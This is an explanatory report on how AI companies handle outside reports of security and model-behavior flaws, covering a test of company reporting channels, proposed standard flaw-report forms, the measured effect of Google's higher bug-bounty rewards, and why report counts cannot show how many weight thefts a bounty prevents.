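In February 2024 an independent reviewer checked companies more directly by sending them test reports to see how they responded. The reviewer also read their procedures and gave each company a mark out of 20. The review covered 15 of the White House signatories, with Google DeepMind marked separately from the rest of Google.

Google and Nvidia got full marks, Stability AI got 1, and the average was about 11. A company could have earned 17, enough for the top five, just by listing an email address and answering messages. Companies handled reports of ordinary security flaws better than reports about a model's behavior. They were clearly able to run a working inbox, since the reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes.

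The results differ sharply from the scores based on published documents. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic the two highest overall scores, but the companies got only 12 and 13 out of 20 in the test. Nvidia got 20, although it met just half of the 30 indicators. A company with strong published commitments may still be slow to answer an email from a stranger. The test is now out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both since rebuilt their reporting channels. It also didn't record whether companies paid for reports.

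Outsiders still had trouble disclosing flaws two years later. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many frontier labs before release. Its researchers have personal contacts at the labs, but they still find that companies dispute how severe a flaw is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

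Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws. For flaws in a model's answers, the report would include how often the bad answer appears. This would help with cases like Google's, where an attack worked for the researcher but not for Google's staff.

FLARE-AI, the 2026 project by Longpre and colleagues, turned this idea into a working form. Besides the missing triage details and unshared reports described earlier, their review of existing systems identified three problems:

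- Researchers often don't know that a reporting channel exists.
- The rules on what each channel accepts are unclear, and each channel classifies flaws differently.
- Few forms warn people that merely possessing some evidence, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, can be a crime.

The new form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read, and the reporter can download it or send it to any of several dozen developers, government agencies and databases at once. By default, the software keeps no copy on its own servers, which would otherwise be an obvious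 target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

A shared reporting form would help most with flaws that affect several companies, such as the one exploited by the 2024 extraction attack, whose discoverers had to notify each vulnerable service. It would help less with an open storage server, which only one company can fix. It could also worsen the flood of AI-written reports, since a careless sender could reach dozens of companies with one submission. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes by having security researchers report flaws they had already found, then corrected the parts of the form that confused the researchers. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

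### What higher rewards buy

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty for flaws in the most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Serena Wang of Google, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of higher pay by comparing the 18 months before the change with the six months from July on, using 957 confirmed flaws from 487 people.

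Google received about 13 more flaws a month after the change, an increase of roughly 37 percent, but it is hard to be sure the rewards caused this. When the researchers tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, they estimated 10 extra flaws a month, with an uncertainty range from 8 fewer to 28 more.

The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. Google received three more reports of them a month in its most sensitive systems, and the test for a sudden jump gave a result that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. Two Google bounties that kept their old rewards showed no significant change. One was the abuse program, which at the time handled AI flaws, including model theft.

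| Kind of report | Flaws a month, before | Flaws a month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in what people supply divided by the percentage change in what they earn. For severe flaws it was 0.24, because their number rose by 55 percent while the average reward rose by 230 percent, and for exceptional reports it was 1.34. Both estimates are rough, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 5.39.

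Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $23,000 to about $116,000. For the extra $93,000, it got roughly five and a half more flaws, at about $17,000 each. That is more than twice the new average reward, because Google now also pays the higher price for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The same calculation for exceptional reports gives nearly the same figure. $17,000 is very cheap for a flaw that opens a path to a frontier model's weights, but a company would have to consider whether most other flaws are worth that much.

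The number of newcomers each month barely changed, but the higher rewards seem to have attracted a small group of very productive people and led some existing participants to look for harder flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who choose work for the money, from people who come across a flaw while using a product and report it for other reasons.

This evidence supports the critics of Google's low reward for model theft. Finding a way to extract a model takes a professional, and professionals apparently respond to higher pay. But the study didn't cover model theft, and it may overstate what would happen if every lab raised its rewards together. The researchers knew of no major competing program that changed its rewards during the period, so some of the productive newcomers may have switched from looking for flaws at other companies. That would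 help Google but leave those companies with fewer people finding their flaws. The data also predate the surge in AI-written reports, which higher rewards might now make worse.

### Are bounties cheaper than staff?

The average rewards are this study's closest measure of the cost per valid flaw, but they exclude the time Google's engineers spend on triage. That time could be substantial, since most reports to Google don't lead to a confirmed flaw. Curl's bounty program paid roughly $1,150 per confirmed flaw, which also excludes the work that eventually led its maintainers to end the program.

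There is little direct evidence on whether bounties cost less than hired staff. Piao and colleagues cite earlier studies to support the view that bounties often cost less than a company's own spending on software security. One likely reason is that the company doesn't pay researchers for searches that find nothing.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to staff. A salaried security engineer may find fewer flaws in a year than a crowd of outsiders, but the engineer also designs access controls, reviews code before release, and reads the outsiders' reports and fixes the flaws they find. The comparison matters even less for weights, because staff and hired testers can examine inner systems that bounty hunters are not allowed to test.

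### Why reports and payments don't measure thefts prevented

A fixed flaw prevents a theft only if several things are true. A thief would have found and used the flaw before the company fixed it some other way. The thief would then have been able to get from there to the weights. And no other route would have worked just as well. The expected number of thefts that a bounty prevents is therefore roughly

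reports × chance that a thief uses the flaw × chance of reaching the weights × chance that no other route works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab fixes 100 reported flaws a year and the three chances are 5 percent, 2 percent and 50 percent. The bounty then prevents 0.05 thefts a year, or one every 20 years. If the chance of reaching the weights is 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, it prevents one every 400 years. The lab would publish the same number of reports in both cases, so outsiders can't tell which one applies.

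Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. Google's count rose in 2024, apparently in part because Google paid more for reports, and nothing suggests that its software had become less safe. A new AI tool can also raise the count. A falling count might mean that a lab has few flaws left, or that the best researchers have moved to a program that pays better. Total payments depend on prices that the company sets, so they can rise even when researchers report the same flaws.

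Counting thefts wouldn't show whether a bounty works either, because publicly known thefts of weights are so rare that a lab could go years without one whether its bounty worked or not. Piao and colleagues compared company policies with 320 public AI incidents and warn that such records depend heavily on news coverage. Security failures may be missing because a company fixed them quietly or because nobody detected the attacker, so a lab with no recorded thefts may still have had its weights copied.
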